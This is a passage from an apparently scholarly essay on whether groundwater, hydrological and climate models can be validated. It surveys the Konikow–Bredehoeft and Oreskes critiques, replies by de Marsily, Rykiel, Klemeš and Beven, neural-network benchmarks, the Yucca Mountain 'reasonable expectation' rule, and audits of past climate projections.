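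Bredehoeft described the data behind the figure as limited, and estimating such a rate precisely would require a large sample. If five models in a random sample of twenty had been overturned, the 95% range for the true rate would be about 9% to 49%. His evidence also wasn't independent of the audits above, since he cited published audits of all five early sites.

The true share of wrong conceptual models could be higher than 30%, since a wrong model can go undetected if nobody collects new data. But hydrologists probably remember and write about surprises more than about models that held up, which could make 30% too high. Bredehoeft concluded that models carry an uncertainty that people often fail to recognize and that gets worse in long-term predictions, though he did not conclude that models were useless.

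The audited models were not a random sample. People tend to audit a model when money, health or a reputation is at stake, or when they already suspect a problem. One researcher, Konikow, contributed to published audits of three of the five early sites, in Arizona, Colorado and California. In Idaho, public concern about the waste prompted the drilling. In the Coachella Valley, a sudden increase in imported water gave the old model an unusually severe test. *Tarawa Terrace Flow and Transport Model Post-Audit* (2024) extended a federal health agency's model of dry-cleaning solvent in the groundwater at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, from 1995 to 2008 to compare it with measured concentrations. The audit was filed as an exhibit in a federal lawsuit in August 2025.

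It is hard to say whether the choice of which forecasts to check makes models look better or worse than they are. A striking failure makes a better paper than a forecast that came out roughly right, which would make models look worse. But an agency that relies on a model has little reason to pay for a study that might discredit it, so some failures may go unnoticed. The early audits also concern models from the 1960s and 1970s, which were crude by later standards. Faster computers have since made finer grids and three-dimensional models routine, but forecasts still depend on unknown future pumping rates and incomplete geological data.

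The best remedy would be to audit models on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. South Australia's Department for Environment and Water (DEW 2024) came close to this when it compared one of its models with water levels measured after the calibration. Such checks are still unusual. Kidmose and colleagues undertook the Silkeborg study partly because so few existed, and Voss, in *The future of hydrogeology*, observed that modellers usually use all their data to build and calibrate a model and rarely check it against new data. When a model does fail a check, they adjust it until it fits again, but the revised model has not itself been tested against new data.

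None of the forecasts in the table was checked over much more than two decades, which is long enough to be useful for planning a well field. For a repository that has to hold waste for 10,000 years, the audits mainly show how quickly a well-calibrated model can go wrong but cannot show how much further the errors would grow.

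## Modellers who hold that validation is possible

Many modellers continued to validate their models after reading the case against it, though hardly any claimed to be proving anything. They thought the critics' standard was too strict, and they proposed weaker ones that a model of an aquifer or a river could meet.

### Secure laws and uncertain sites

In 1992 Ghislain de Marsily, P. Combes and P. Goblet objected to the way Konikow and Bredehoeft had applied Popper to groundwater. They argued that a groundwater model has two foundations that nobody seriously disputes. Mass balance "is a principle, not a theory", and Darcy's law is an empirical finding that hydrologists have used in a huge number of cases and that fails only in a few special ones. That leaves the parameters and the geometry of the site in doubt, but modellers can check those by running the model forward and comparing the results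 with data they did not use for calibration. A successful test makes them more confident in the model, though never certain. De Marsily and colleagues said they would be satisfied with "engineering confidence".

According to *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, Konikow and Bredehoeft repeated in their *Reply to comment by G. de Marsily, P. Combes, and P. Goblet* (1992) that the word "valid" misleads the public, and added that it makes hydrogeologists "look foolish to our scientific colleagues". But they agreed that it was useful to revisit old predictions after a few years. Oreskes and colleagues considered de Marsily's position honest but hard to market.

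These answers do not address the argument about laws. A stronger answer is that the laws on their own determine very little about a site. In *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, Xia (2026) develops this answer for models of river catchments, the areas of land that drain to a given point on a river. Xia derives three laws that hold for every catchment. Water is conserved, it flows from higher to lower potential against a resistance, and when a modeller averages varied land into a few stores, the lost detail reappears as a dependence on past weather. These laws restrict the form of the equations. Conservation, for example, requires that water leaving one store arrive in another, but it does not determine how fast the water moves. The modeller needs assumptions and data to determine that.

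The data can also conflict with an accepted law, the conservation of mass. Beven, Page and colleagues (2024), in *UPH Problem 20*, examined storms on the River Kent in north-west England and found some in which the river apparently carried away more water than had fallen as rain. One was Storm Desmond in 2015, which caused the largest flood on record there. The cause is probably poor measurement, since there are no rain gauges on the high ground and flow readings are unreliable in large floods. A model that conserves water cannot reproduce such data, and calibrating it to them may distort its parameters.

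Part of the disagreement about brine at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, one of the most important sites, was whether Darcy's law describes undisturbed salt at all. De Marsily and colleagues were right that a groundwater model is not entirely conjecture, but the critics were never worried about the well-established part.

### Meeting stated requirements

The ecologist Hal Caswell suggested in 1976 that people build models for two purposes, to predict and to understand, and should judge them differently for each. According to the National Academies, Caswell saw models as tools made for stated tasks, like hammers and screwdrivers. On this view, modellers can validate a predictive model by testing its performance, as an engineer would, while a theoretical model is a scientific hypothesis that tests can corroborate or refute. The same model can serve both purposes, so it can be validated as a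 predictor and refuted as a theory, as with Ptolemy's astronomy.

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, turned this idea into a procedure. Before any test, the modeller states what the model is for, how well it has to perform and under what conditions. The modeller then checks the model's output against observations to see whether it meets these criteria. Suppose a town wants to predict the levels in its ten wells to within a metre, for pumping of up to 5,000 cubic metres a day. If the model does this on data the modeller has held back, it is validated for that use. This does not mean that the model is true, or even the best one available. Rykiel cites Oreskes and colleagues to support the point that such a test cannot establish the model's scientific content.

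One difficulty is deciding who sets the requirements. Rykiel acknowledges that ecology has no universal standards and that the most common fault in ecological and environmental modelling is failing to state any criteria. He also allows the criteria to evolve along with the model, especially in research, and a modeller could use that freedom to weaken the criteria until the model meets them.

A badly chosen requirement is as much of a problem as a missing one. CRSTER, the model in the Ohio air pollution case, was supposed to be accurate within a factor of two, a standard that a model can meet while consistently underpredicting the figure on which the legal limit depends. Beven and Lane (2022), in *On (in)validating environmental models*, give a similar warning about floods. If a modeller, by analogy with ordinary statistics, lets a model miss 5% of the observations, that 5% might include all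 the highest flood peaks, which may be the only observations that matter to the people who commissioned the model.

An EPA (1994) white paper tried to answer the critics with a definite procedure for models of people's exposure to pollutants. The procedure combined peer review with statistical measures of fit. Outside reviewers make it harder for modellers to choose a standard that suits them, but are less likely to catch an error that the whole field shares, such as the missing reactions in the early ozone models.

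Changes in conditions are a more serious problem. In Rykiel's scheme, validation holds only for the context of the test, which includes every assumption about the real system, stated or not. If the context changes, the modeller has to validate the model again. This rule is sensible, but under it nobody can validate a forecast of how a waste repository will behave in 8,000 years, because the observations for the new test will not exist until then. Rykiel's definition therefore leads to the same conclusion as the critics' argument in the case that started the dispute.

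Rykiel also distinguishes validation from credibility, which is enough belief in a model to justify acting on it. How much belief is enough depends partly on the consequences of the decision, and Rykiel considers this a subjective judgement. A regulator could therefore accept that a model has passed its tests and still decline to rely on it.

### A model of one site and a general modelling system

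Refsgaard and Knudsen (1996), in *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models*, tested three modelling systems of differing complexity on three catchments in Zimbabwe. They held that a modeller can validate a model only for a particular site, by showing that it predicts within acceptable limits of accuracy for periods outside the calibration period. Validating the general system used to build the model, they wrote, "will never be possible".

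Critics can point out that this arrangement protects a system from its failures. Beven and Lane describe a blind test of one system, SHE, in which researchers set the pass marks before running the model and treated the catchment as if it had no flow record to calibrate against. The model failed some of the tests, but hydrologists continued to use SHE widely. Another team applied SWAT, which hydrologists have used on hundreds of catchments, and could not get acceptable results for both river flow and phosphorus, even after calibration. In each case a defender can blame the parameters or the input data for that site. Tests cannot help hydrologists decide whether to use a system on the next river if no number of successes can validate it and no failure counts against it.

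Refsgaard and Knudsen are right that testing a system on a finite set of catchments cannot show that it will work everywhere. A long record of tests can still show how often it works, which is what someone choosing a system needs to know.

### Klemeš's four tests

Refsgaard and Knudsen took their tests from Vít Klemeš's *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (1986). Klemeš, a former president of the International Association of Hydrological Sciences, wanted a model's test to be as hard as its intended task. His testing scheme has four levels.

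1. In the split-sample test, the modeller divides a river's record into two periods, calibrates the model on one and tests it on the other. This suits a model that will be used on the same river under similar conditions, for example to fill gaps in the record.
2. In the proxy-basin test, the modeller calibrates on one catchment and uses the same parameters to predict the flow in a neighbouring one. This imitates forecasting for a river that has no gauge.
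3. In the differential split-sample test, the two periods have contrasting climates. The modeller may calibrate on wet years and test on dry ones, which is a rehearsal for predicting the effects of climate change.
4. In the proxy-basin differential test, both the catchment and the climate change. The modeller calibrates on one catchment in wet years and predicts the flow of its neighbour in dry years.

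Klemeš made modest claims for these tests, writing that passing them completely was necessary for a model to be adequate but not sufficient. In print, Klemeš hoped that the tests would curb exaggerated claims. Many years later, in a private message to Andréassian, Klemeš recalled expecting modellers to use any available excuse to avoid them. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* quotes the message, in which Klemeš wrote that those with products to market "know only too well that they would not pass it."

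The prediction was largely right. Beven and Lane report that few studies have gone beyond the simple split-sample test. Modellers also have a respectable reason to avoid even that test, because data held back for it cannot be used in calibration. Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018), in *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*, found that models calibrated on the full record were more robust than those calibrated on part of it. A modeller who wants the best forecast may therefore have no data left to test it. One compromise is to test the model first and then recalibrate it on the full record, although the final model then differs slightly from the one that passed the test.

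Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, applied the third test on one of the largest scales so far. They used three simple models, with four to seven adjustable parameters, on 216 catchments in south-east Australia, where rainfall varies greatly from decade to decade. They calibrated each model on every ten-year period in the record, and tested each calibration on all the ten-year periods that did not overlap with it. This gave each model about 125 tests per catchment, or some 27,000 in total.

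To separate the effect of moving the parameters from the model's ordinary errors, they calculated

$$\text{loss}=\frac{\varepsilon_{D\to R}}{\varepsilon_{R\to R}}-1$$

where $\varepsilon_{D\to R}$ is the error in period $R$ with parameters from period $D$, and $\varepsilon_{R\to R}$ is the error in period $R$ with parameters calibrated on $R$ itself. A loss of 0.2 means that the borrowed parameters made the error 20% larger.

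When the two periods had similar climates, the typical loss was 18 to 20%. When the calibration period was 15% wetter than the test period, the loss rose to about 30% for two of the models and 40% for the third. Parameters from wet periods made the models overestimate river flow in dry ones, and parameters from dry periods had the opposite effect. A 10 to 20% difference in rainfall, together with a small change in evaporation, caused an average error of about 20% in the total volume of water. An error that large could matter a great deal when planning a reservoir for a drier climate.

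Individual catchments differed widely from these averages. On the Rose River, the parameters worked about equally well whichever decade they came from. On Pranjip Creek, the simulated flows depended heavily on whether the calibration years had been wet or dry. The worst cases tended to be catchments where little of the rain reaches the river, but Coron and colleagues found no other link between the size of the problem and the characteristics of the catchment or its climate. A modeller with records of only a few decades of steady weather would have had no reliable way to know which kind of river they were modelling.

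This supports the critics' view that a passed test shows little about how a model will perform when conditions change. The post-audit of the Coachella Valley model supports it too, since that model did reasonably well until the water rose into dry sediment. But the modellers found and measured the Australian problem with their own test, and they could not have done that from the argument about open systems.

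### Prediction without theory

*On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, written thirty years after de Marsily's reply, concludes that validation is "possible and necessary". Its author, Vazken Andréassian, builds on Caswell's distinction between a model's power to predict and its power to explain. He argues that modellers should judge the two separately, with the model's purpose and scale in mind. They should also test its predictions on data they did not use for calibration, and if possible on data that force the model to extrapolate.

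Neural networks are an extreme case of a model with predictive power alone. Hydrologists often use a type called an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries information forward from one day to the next. They train it on weather and river records from hundreds of catchments, without telling it anything about how water moves through soil. A common score for such models is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

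$$\text{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_k(\hat{Q}_k-Q_k)^2}{\sum_k(\bar{Q}-Q_k)^2}$$

where $Q_k$ is the measured flow on day $k$, $\hat{Q}_k$ the predicted flow and $\bar{Q}$ the average measured flow. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average every day scores 0.

Several recent studies have given learned models something like Klemeš's second test. In *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026), researchers randomly divided 892 gauging stations into halves, trained one model on each half, and tested each model on the other half. The median score across all the stations was 0.602 on the Kling–Gupta efficiency, another measure on which 1 is perfect. This is a fairly easy test, because with a random split, most stations in one half probably have similar ones in the other.

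Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBench*, set a harder test. They sorted 162 American river basins into six groups by climate, terrain, soil and similar attributes, then trained each model on five groups and tested it on the sixth, so it had to predict an unfamiliar type of river. The table compares the median NSE on this test with the score for basins whose earlier records were in the training data. HBV is a simple conventional model. The researchers calibrated it to each basin for the first column and ran it with parameters from other basins for the second.

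| Model | Basins with records | Unfamiliar basins |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.674 | 0.484 |
| LSTM designed to use basin attributes | 0.633 | 0.529 |
| Transformer | 0.558 | 0.306 |
| HBV | 0.482 | 0.416 |

The best model on familiar rivers was not the best on unfamiliar ones. All the models did worse in dry years than in wet ones. On the days of highest flow, the learned models underpredicted by 27 to 44%, compared with 13% for the US government's physically based National Water Model. The drop in the scores is more informative than their level, because Sun and colleagues trained the networks only briefly and on few inputs. Well-tuned LSTMs have reached 0.74 to 0.76 on a standard set of American basins.

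A single score can also hide errors that cancel. In a larger sample that included 492 dry basins, the LSTM overpredicted low flows in those basins by about 219% and underpredicted peaks by about 30%, yet its overall score there was no worse than mediocre. Someone who required an NSE of 0.5 would have accepted, or almost accepted, the model for use in both droughts and floods.

Good predictions do not show whether a model describes the catchment correctly, either. Xia used AI agents to help build a conventional model with 35 parameters per catchment and no neural network in its daily calculations. In years held back from training, its median NSE was 0.863 for British catchments and 0.765 for American ones, while an LSTM scored 0.869 and 0.751. On 505 drier Australian catchments that had played no part in designing the model, it scored 0.778 and the LSTM 0.762. Nonuniqueness therefore extends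 to models with almost nothing in common, since one made of water stores and physical laws predicts about as well as one that contains neither.

Andréassian can reply that the two models differ in explanatory power, which is why modellers should judge explanatory power separately. But it is harder to validate than predictive power. The same article cites the statistician Galit Shmueli's view that explanatory models "can never be confirmed and are harder to contradict" than predictive ones. Predictive tests are enough for a forecast of next week's river level, but no such test exists for a repository's behaviour over 10,000 years, and a regulator has to rely on the explanation.

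The large samples do weaken Refsgaard and Knudsen's view that validation happens one site at a time, though there was little alternative when a study covered three catchments. A modeller who has tested a modelling system on hundreds of rivers can estimate how well it will probably perform on the next one, as long as that river resembles those in the sample. The tests on unfamiliar basins give some idea of how well it performs on rivers that don't.

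### Rejecting models instead of validating them

Keith Beven, the hydrologist behind the equifinality thesis, proposes with Lane that modellers replace validation with invalidation. A modeller would ask what would be a good enough reason to reject a model, and keep the models that there is no such reason to reject.

In *On hypothesis testing in hydrology* (2018), Beven insists that the modeller set "limits of acceptability" before running any simulations and base them on how wrong the measurements could be. It makes no sense to reject a model for missing a recorded flow by 10% if the record could be wrong by 20%. The modeller then runs the model with many randomly chosen parameter sets, discards every set whose results fall outside the limits, and makes forecasts with the rest.

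For the River Kent, Beven and colleagues derived the limits from the runoff coefficient, the share of a storm's rain that leaves as river flow. Suppose 40 millimetres of rain fell in a storm and 24 left as river flow, giving a coefficient of 0.6. The recorded flow peaked at 100 cubic metres a second. If the coefficient ranged from 0.45 to 0.75 in similar storms, the true flow might plausibly have been between 0.75 and 1.25 times the recorded flow, so the limits for the peak are 75 and 125. The table adds two more invented floods and three models, with flows in cubic metres a second. The limits are tighter for the largest flood, as they tended to be on the Kent.

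| Recorded peak | Limits | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75–125 | 98 | 80 | 128 |
| 60 | 42–80 | 62 | 78 | 60 |
| 200 | 185–220 | 182 | 190 | 205 |

Model A is below the lower limit on the largest flood and model C is above the upper limit on the first, so only model B is accepted. Model A would have ranked first by the usual measure, root mean squared error, with about 11 against about 17 for B. If a fourth flood then peaked at 30, with limits of 20 and 41, and model B gave 45, all three models would have been rejected.

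Beven and colleagues tried 100,000 parameter sets on the Kent and had to reject all of them when they applied the limits at every time step. Some of the rejected sets had efficiency scores above 0.9, which most modellers would consider excellent.

When every model fails, the modeller can look for a better model, collect better data or reconsider the limits. Beven and colleagues reconsidered the limits. These had allowed for errors in the volume of water but not in its timing, so they added two hours either way. They also compared flows in order of size, instead of moment by moment, and let a model miss up to 5% of them. For flows above 10 cubic metres a second, 2,064 parameter sets passed. None of these had the highest efficiency scores, because some of the sets with the best overall fit did worse on the peaks. The researchers think the sets that passed may be fit for predicting flood peaks,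 the purpose of the project, but not for predicting the full range of flows.

A critic will notice that the limits became looser after the strict test had rejected every model. The reasons were good, since rain gauges and model time steps do introduce timing errors. But those errors could have been foreseen before the test, and a less scrupulous modeller could find an equally plausible reason for any allowance they needed. Setting the limits in advance protects against this only if the modeller accepts the result or openly records the change.

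Beven and Lane acknowledge that the choice is not objective. They recommend discussing what counts as fit for purpose with the people affected, keeping an audit trail of every decision, and accepting that the evaluators may need evaluating too. They also say that any acceptance of a parameter set is conditional, because a set that passed on past storms may fail under future conditions, and a random search may have missed better sets.

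In practice, the models that survive Beven's method are close to what Rykiel calls validated models, because both have met requirements stated for a particular use. Beven's method has two advantages. It ties the requirements to the quality of the data, and it usually leaves the modeller with several models whose differing forecasts show some of the uncertainty. Its main weakness is that rejecting a model has little effect unless modellers then stop using it, and the history of SHE suggests that they often don't.

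### How much of the dispute is about a word

Oreskes proposed in 1998 that modellers speak of evaluating models instead of validating them. Her example was models of lead in the environment. Scientists do not fully understand how the body processes lead and can hardly measure how much a particular child swallows. They also use measurements of many children at one time to represent one child's exposure over many years, and assume that conditions will stay the same. She concluded that nobody can demonstrate such a model's reliability before it is used. She argued that "calling a model validated does not make it valid", but acknowledged that changing the word would not remove these uncertainties.

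The proposal had some success. The National Research Council adopted "evaluation" in 2007, partly because some of the older terms suggest that a model needs approval only once. Hydrologists were harder to persuade. The journal *Ground Water* reprinted the 1993 editorial against "validation" with Bredehoeft and Konikow's *Reflections on our Model Validation editorial* (2012), but the word is still in common use. Andréassian thinks Oreskes's suggestion sensible but doubts that anyone can change such habits by decree. French speakers, for example, still say "sport" rather than the old French *desport*, although they accepted *ordinateur* in place of "computer".

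The dispute over validation is almost entirely verbal where it concerns a model's past performance, because the disputed claim can be restated without the word "valid". Instead of saying that the Kent model is valid, a hydrologist could say that 2,064 parameter sets reproduced the larger flows of 2015 within limits based on past storms, with an allowance for timing. De Marsily, Rykiel, Beven and Oreskes could all accept that sentence. They also agree that nobody can prove a model true and that models are worth testing against new data.

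The disagreement is no longer only about words when the hydrologist adds that the model will therefore predict what happens after people change the landscape to slow down floods, which is what the Kent project was meant to find out. Whether that follows depends on the river and the model, not on the definition of "validated". The Australian tests suggest that a model will often predict less well after the change than before it. Modellers can sometimes measure how much less well, but they usually don't.

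A modeller who used "validated" in Rykiel's modest sense could easily have misled a regulator working from the official definition, without saying anything false. Modellers can keep the word if they say each time which tests the model passed and for what use, but the word then adds little.

### What the Yucca Mountain rule asks for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide what it would accept, regardless of what modellers called it. In 1992 Congress told the commission to align its requirements with new Environmental Protection Agency standards for Yucca Mountain, which would limit the radiation dose to an individual. The commission proposed a rule in February 1999 and published the final version, *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository*, in November 2001.

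Under the rule, there must be a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will comply. The commission's definition, *§ 63.304 Reasonable expectation*, requires "less than absolute proof because absolute proof is impossible to attain" for waste disposal, given the uncertainty of long-term projections. Applicants may not leave out important parameters simply because they are hard to quantify, and they should focus on the full range of reasonable parameter values, not only the extremes.

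This accepts the critics' main conclusion but removes its legal effect. The commission has to be satisfied, on the whole record, that the site will meet the standard. A model is one part of that record, and the commission does not have to find it valid. The definition gives no probability at which an expectation becomes reasonable, so the commissioners themselves have to decide who sets the requirements.

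The definition deals better with uncertain parameters than with a wrong conceptual model, since trying every reasonable parameter value does not correct a mistake that all the runs share. Another part of the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, helps somewhat by letting the commission supplement the calculations with qualitative judgements, for example about the diversity of the barriers around the waste. If a metal container and the surrounding rock hold the waste back in different ways, the container may still work when the model is wrong about the rock. This protects against mistakes nobody has found, provided the same mistake has not undermined both barriers.

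## Whether the argument holds for climate models

Oreskes and colleagues applied their argument to climate models in 1994, and in principle all three premises hold. A climate model divides the air and the ocean into grid cells and solves equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in each one, much as a groundwater model solves a water balance. Clouds and many other important processes are smaller than a cell, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas calibrated to past climate. But climate models have a much better forecasting record than the groundwater models that auditors checked, at least for global temperature.

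### Norton and Suppe's reply

The philosophers Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe answered the 1994 paper in a 2001 chapter, "Why Atmospheric Modeling Is Good Science". Iseda (2013), in *シミュレーションの認識論に何ができるか* ("What can the epistemology of simulation do?"), summarizes the chapter as a defence of the view that simulations can produce knowledge in the way experiments do. On this account, Oreskes and colleagues were wrong to treat reliance on models and assumptions as a special weakness of simulation, because scientists use models everywhere. They have to process raw readings before they can interpret them, and they often fill gaps in the data with assumptions. When they can't observe something directly, they measure something else and use a model to connect the two.

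For example, scientists cannot directly measure the air temperature of 457,000 years ago, so they measure the oxygen isotopes in ice of that age from an ice core and infer the temperature from the known relation between the isotopes and temperature.

Norton and Suppe described simulation in similar terms. The modeller starts with an abstract description of the atmosphere, simplifies it until a computer can handle it, and calibrates the result as one would an instrument. Some of the simplifications are false. For instance, the atmosphere does not consist of separate layers, but a modeller can assume that it does and avoid claims that depend on the layers. If many solutions fit the data, the modeller should look for results that all of them share.

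In the climateprediction.net project, members of the public ran a climate model on their home computers with carbon dioxide at twice its preindustrial level. Oreskes reports that nearly all of the 2,579 simulations showed warming of between 2 and 8°C. These results support the claim that the earth will warm, but not a precise figure for how much.

Norton and Suppe rebut the part of the 1994 argument about assumptions hidden in data. Temperatures inferred from ice cores also depend on assumptions, yet few people conclude that ice cores are useful only for guiding further study. On proof, however, Norton and Suppe only change the standard from showing that a model is true to making carefully worded claims that are probably right. Oreskes and colleagues could accept such claims as well confirmed and still deny that anyone had verified the model.

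The comparison with experiments is less convincing. Roush argues that experiments are epistemically superior to simulations, and one reason to agree is that a real system contains factors the experimenter has never thought of. Instruments in Antarctica registered the loss of ozone, but the models lacked the chemistry behind it, so no run of them could have revealed the loss. Climate models are also harder to calibrate than instruments. A thermometer maker can test a thermometer across the whole range in which people will use it, while climate modellers have only the past to calibrate against, and, as Iseda notes, it contains no release of greenhouse gases comparable to the present one.

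### Seventeen old projections

A record of successful forecasts would be a stronger reply. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), searched for old projections of global average surface temperature that stated how much carbon dioxide the modellers expected. They found 14 in papers published between 1970 and 1993, and added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They analysed a projection from the IPCC's 2007 report separately, because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

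They compared each of the 17 projections with five temperature records, from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

Some of the modellers had assumed the wrong emissions, which is the climate equivalent of assuming the wrong pumping. To allow for this, Hausfather and colleagues compared warming with forcing, the change in the earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other drivers, in watts per square metre. For each projection and for the real world, they calculated

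$$\text{implied TCR}=F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

where $\Delta T$ is the warming, $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing from human causes, and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7. (TCR stands for transient climate response, the warming at the time carbon dioxide has doubled.) This does roughly the same job as rerunning a groundwater model with the actual pumping. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed.

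The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which featured in testimony to Congress. It overestimated the later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also rose 27% faster than the real forcing. Per unit of forcing, the model warmed about a fifth too much (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is consistent with the observations within the uncertainty. Part of the excess may come from comparing modeled air temperatures with records that use water temperatures at sea, which makes models look about 7% too warm.

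Correcting for forcing changed five projections from failing to passing and one, J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, from passing to failing. The average skill score was 0.69 on both measures, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than assuming that temperatures will stay the same.

Mitchell's projection and several others from the 1970s contained two errors that offset each other. They ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made the models respond too strongly, and they left out every driver except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. Wallace Broecker, who made one of these projections in 1975, later published an article called "When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons". The Blue River groundwater forecast also came close to the truth because its errors offset each other. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, took the study as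 a reason to believe that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons", but these early successes are poor evidence for that.

The 17 projections are also not all independent tests, since three are scenarios from Hansen's 1988 model. The record is still impressive, because scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades, and anyone who had extended that trend would have got the direction wrong.

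### Why a global average is easier to forecast than a well

The earth as a whole gains and loses energy almost entirely through radiation, and this limits how far its average temperature can stray. As long as forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean has hardly warmed, a very simple balance describes the response:

$$\Delta F=(\lambda+\kappa)\,\Delta T$$

Here, for each degree of warming, $\lambda$ is the extra heat that the earth radiates to space and $\kappa$ is the extra heat that goes into the deep ocean. If $\lambda$ is 1.2 and $\kappa$ is 0.7 watts per square metre per degree, a doubling of carbon dioxide produces 3.7/1.9, or about 1.9°C, of warming. This calculation doesn't require knowing where the rain will fall. An aquifer obeys a balance too, but the level in one well depends on the surrounding rock and on nearby pumping.

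Averaging also removes many local errors. If a model is typically wrong by 2°C in each of 100 regions, and the errors are independent, the error in the average is only $2/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.2°C. Errors that all the regions share do not cancel. In central Arizona, averaging over 77 wells would have reduced the 47-foot scatter between wells to about 5 feet if the errors had been independent, but it would not have reduced the 73-foot bias, which came from the pumping estimates. For climate, the energy balance limits the shared error as well.

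Even here, different models fit the same measurements. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 and $\kappa$ is 1.0, the sum is still 1.9 and the warming so far is the same. But the deep ocean eventually stops taking up extra heat, and the warming then depends on $\lambda$ alone. The model with the higher $\lambda$ ends at 3.7/1.2, or 3.1°C, and the other at 3.7/0.9, or 4.1°C. As with the aquifer between two lakes, a different kind of measurement can tell the models apart. After one degree of warming, the deep ocean should be gaining 0.7 watts per square metre if the model with the higher $\lambda$ is right, and 1.0 if the other is.

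### Where climate models do worse

Models are less reliable for regional changes. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well modelled trends match observations in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*. According to *Confronting climate models with observations*, a summary on the US government's climate website, models have correctly captured rising temperatures and heavier downpours in extreme storms. But they often get long-term trends in temperature and circulation wrong in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean.

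The Pacific errors give reason to doubt forecasts of regional rainfall, because the pattern of warm and cool water there affects where rain falls across much of the world. Someone planning a reservoir needs a forecast of rain in one river basin, which is more like a forecast of the water level in a well than a forecast of the planet's average temperature.

These failures should lower confidence in the models somewhat. If a climate model gains support by fitting several variables, as the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues in *Confirmation and Climate Models* (2009), it should lose some when it fits one variable but misses another. Duhem's problem arises here too, though, because it is hard to say which part of the model is at fault. A Japanese blog post (2025) quotes the review's possible explanations, which include a wrong response to the forcing, wrong forcing data, and natural variations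 that are too small in the model.

More data do not always quickly settle whether climate models agree with observations. Antarctic sea ice expanded for the first 35 years of satellite records, then fell to record lows over the next ten. Some researchers argued that the decline had brought the models closer to the observations. Roach and Polvani (2026) compared the observed ice with many simulations and reached a different conclusion.

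Newer models are not always better constrained. RealClimate reported that the CMIP6 generation of models gave too wide a range of values for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It argued that the models would need to be weighted in official projections to screen out values that other evidence makes implausible. This is close to Beven's proposal to reject models instead of validating them.

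### Weather models and daily scores

Weather models use much of the same physics as climate models, but forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. Steyn and Galmarini (2008), in *Evaluating the Predictive and Explanatory Value of Atmospheric Numerical Models*, accept that a numerical model and its test data form an open system, and that nobody can prove such a model true. They reject the conclusion that models are mainly useful for guiding research. Weather services constantly compare forecasts with the weather, calculate skill scores and use them to improve the models. Steyn and Galmarini call it "unreasonably critical" to question the value of these forecasts.

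They also thought the 1994 paper had done some harm. In nine of the atmospheric papers that cited it, they found that the claim that validation is impossible had discouraged the researchers from evaluating their models fully, an effect the 1994 paper was almost certainly not meant to have.

The success of weather forecasts is only limited evidence for climate models. Rood points out that an excellent weather model is not automatically an excellent climate model, or vice versa. Climate modellers also get far fewer chances than weather forecasters to learn from mistakes, as Oreskes noted in 2003. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, 15 years is the shortest period over which it is reasonable to compare trends, because temperatures vary so much from year to year. A weather service can check more than 5,000 daily forecasts in that time.

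Daily scores can still miss a weakness in rare conditions, such as storms stronger than any in a model's training data. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues showed this in a 2025 paper in *PNAS* on FourCastNet, a neural network that learns to forecast from past weather. They trained one version on data without any category 3 to 5 hurricanes or typhoons, then tested it on category 5 storms. Its forecasts of ordinary global weather were about as accurate as those of the version trained on all the data, but it could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

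### How politicians used the argument

Opponents of climate policy have often used the limits of models as a reason to dismiss climate science. In 2004 ExxonMobil ran advertisements in the *New York Times* which, according to Oreskes, suggested that the science was far too uncertain to justify action. In July 2002 a House subcommittee held a hearing, *The U.S. National Climate Change Assessment*, on whether the models gave "a useful picture of regional climate". That was a fair question, given how models perform on regional trends.

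Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, defined the scientific method as depending on "a repeated validation of the results". According to Skeptical Science, he believed that the need for verification ruled out all long-range prediction, and he called alarming predictions "nothing more than wild guesses". In March 2017 the committee held a hearing on the subject, *Climate Science: Assumptions, Policy Implications, and the Scientific Method*. Science Feedback's *House Science Hearing on Climate Science* examined the claim that current models are "not fit for the purpose" of explaining recent warming or predicting future change.

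It is unclear whether Smith or the others took any of this from the 1994 paper. Smith's argument resembles the paper's, but Smith's conclusion does not follow, because a forecast that nobody can prove may still be far better than a guess. The 17 old projections are good evidence that some climate forecasts are far better than guesses.

The physicist Freeman Dyson's objection, quoted in Skeptical Science's *How reliable are climate models?*, is more careful. He complained that models are "full of fudge factors that are fitted to the existing climate" and may not work in a world with more carbon dioxide. This is the 1994 paper's point about calibration. The old projections are a partial answer, since carbon dioxide rose by about a quarter between 1970 and 2017, but they can't show how models will perform if carbon dioxide rises much further.

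### Oreskes on models and the consensus

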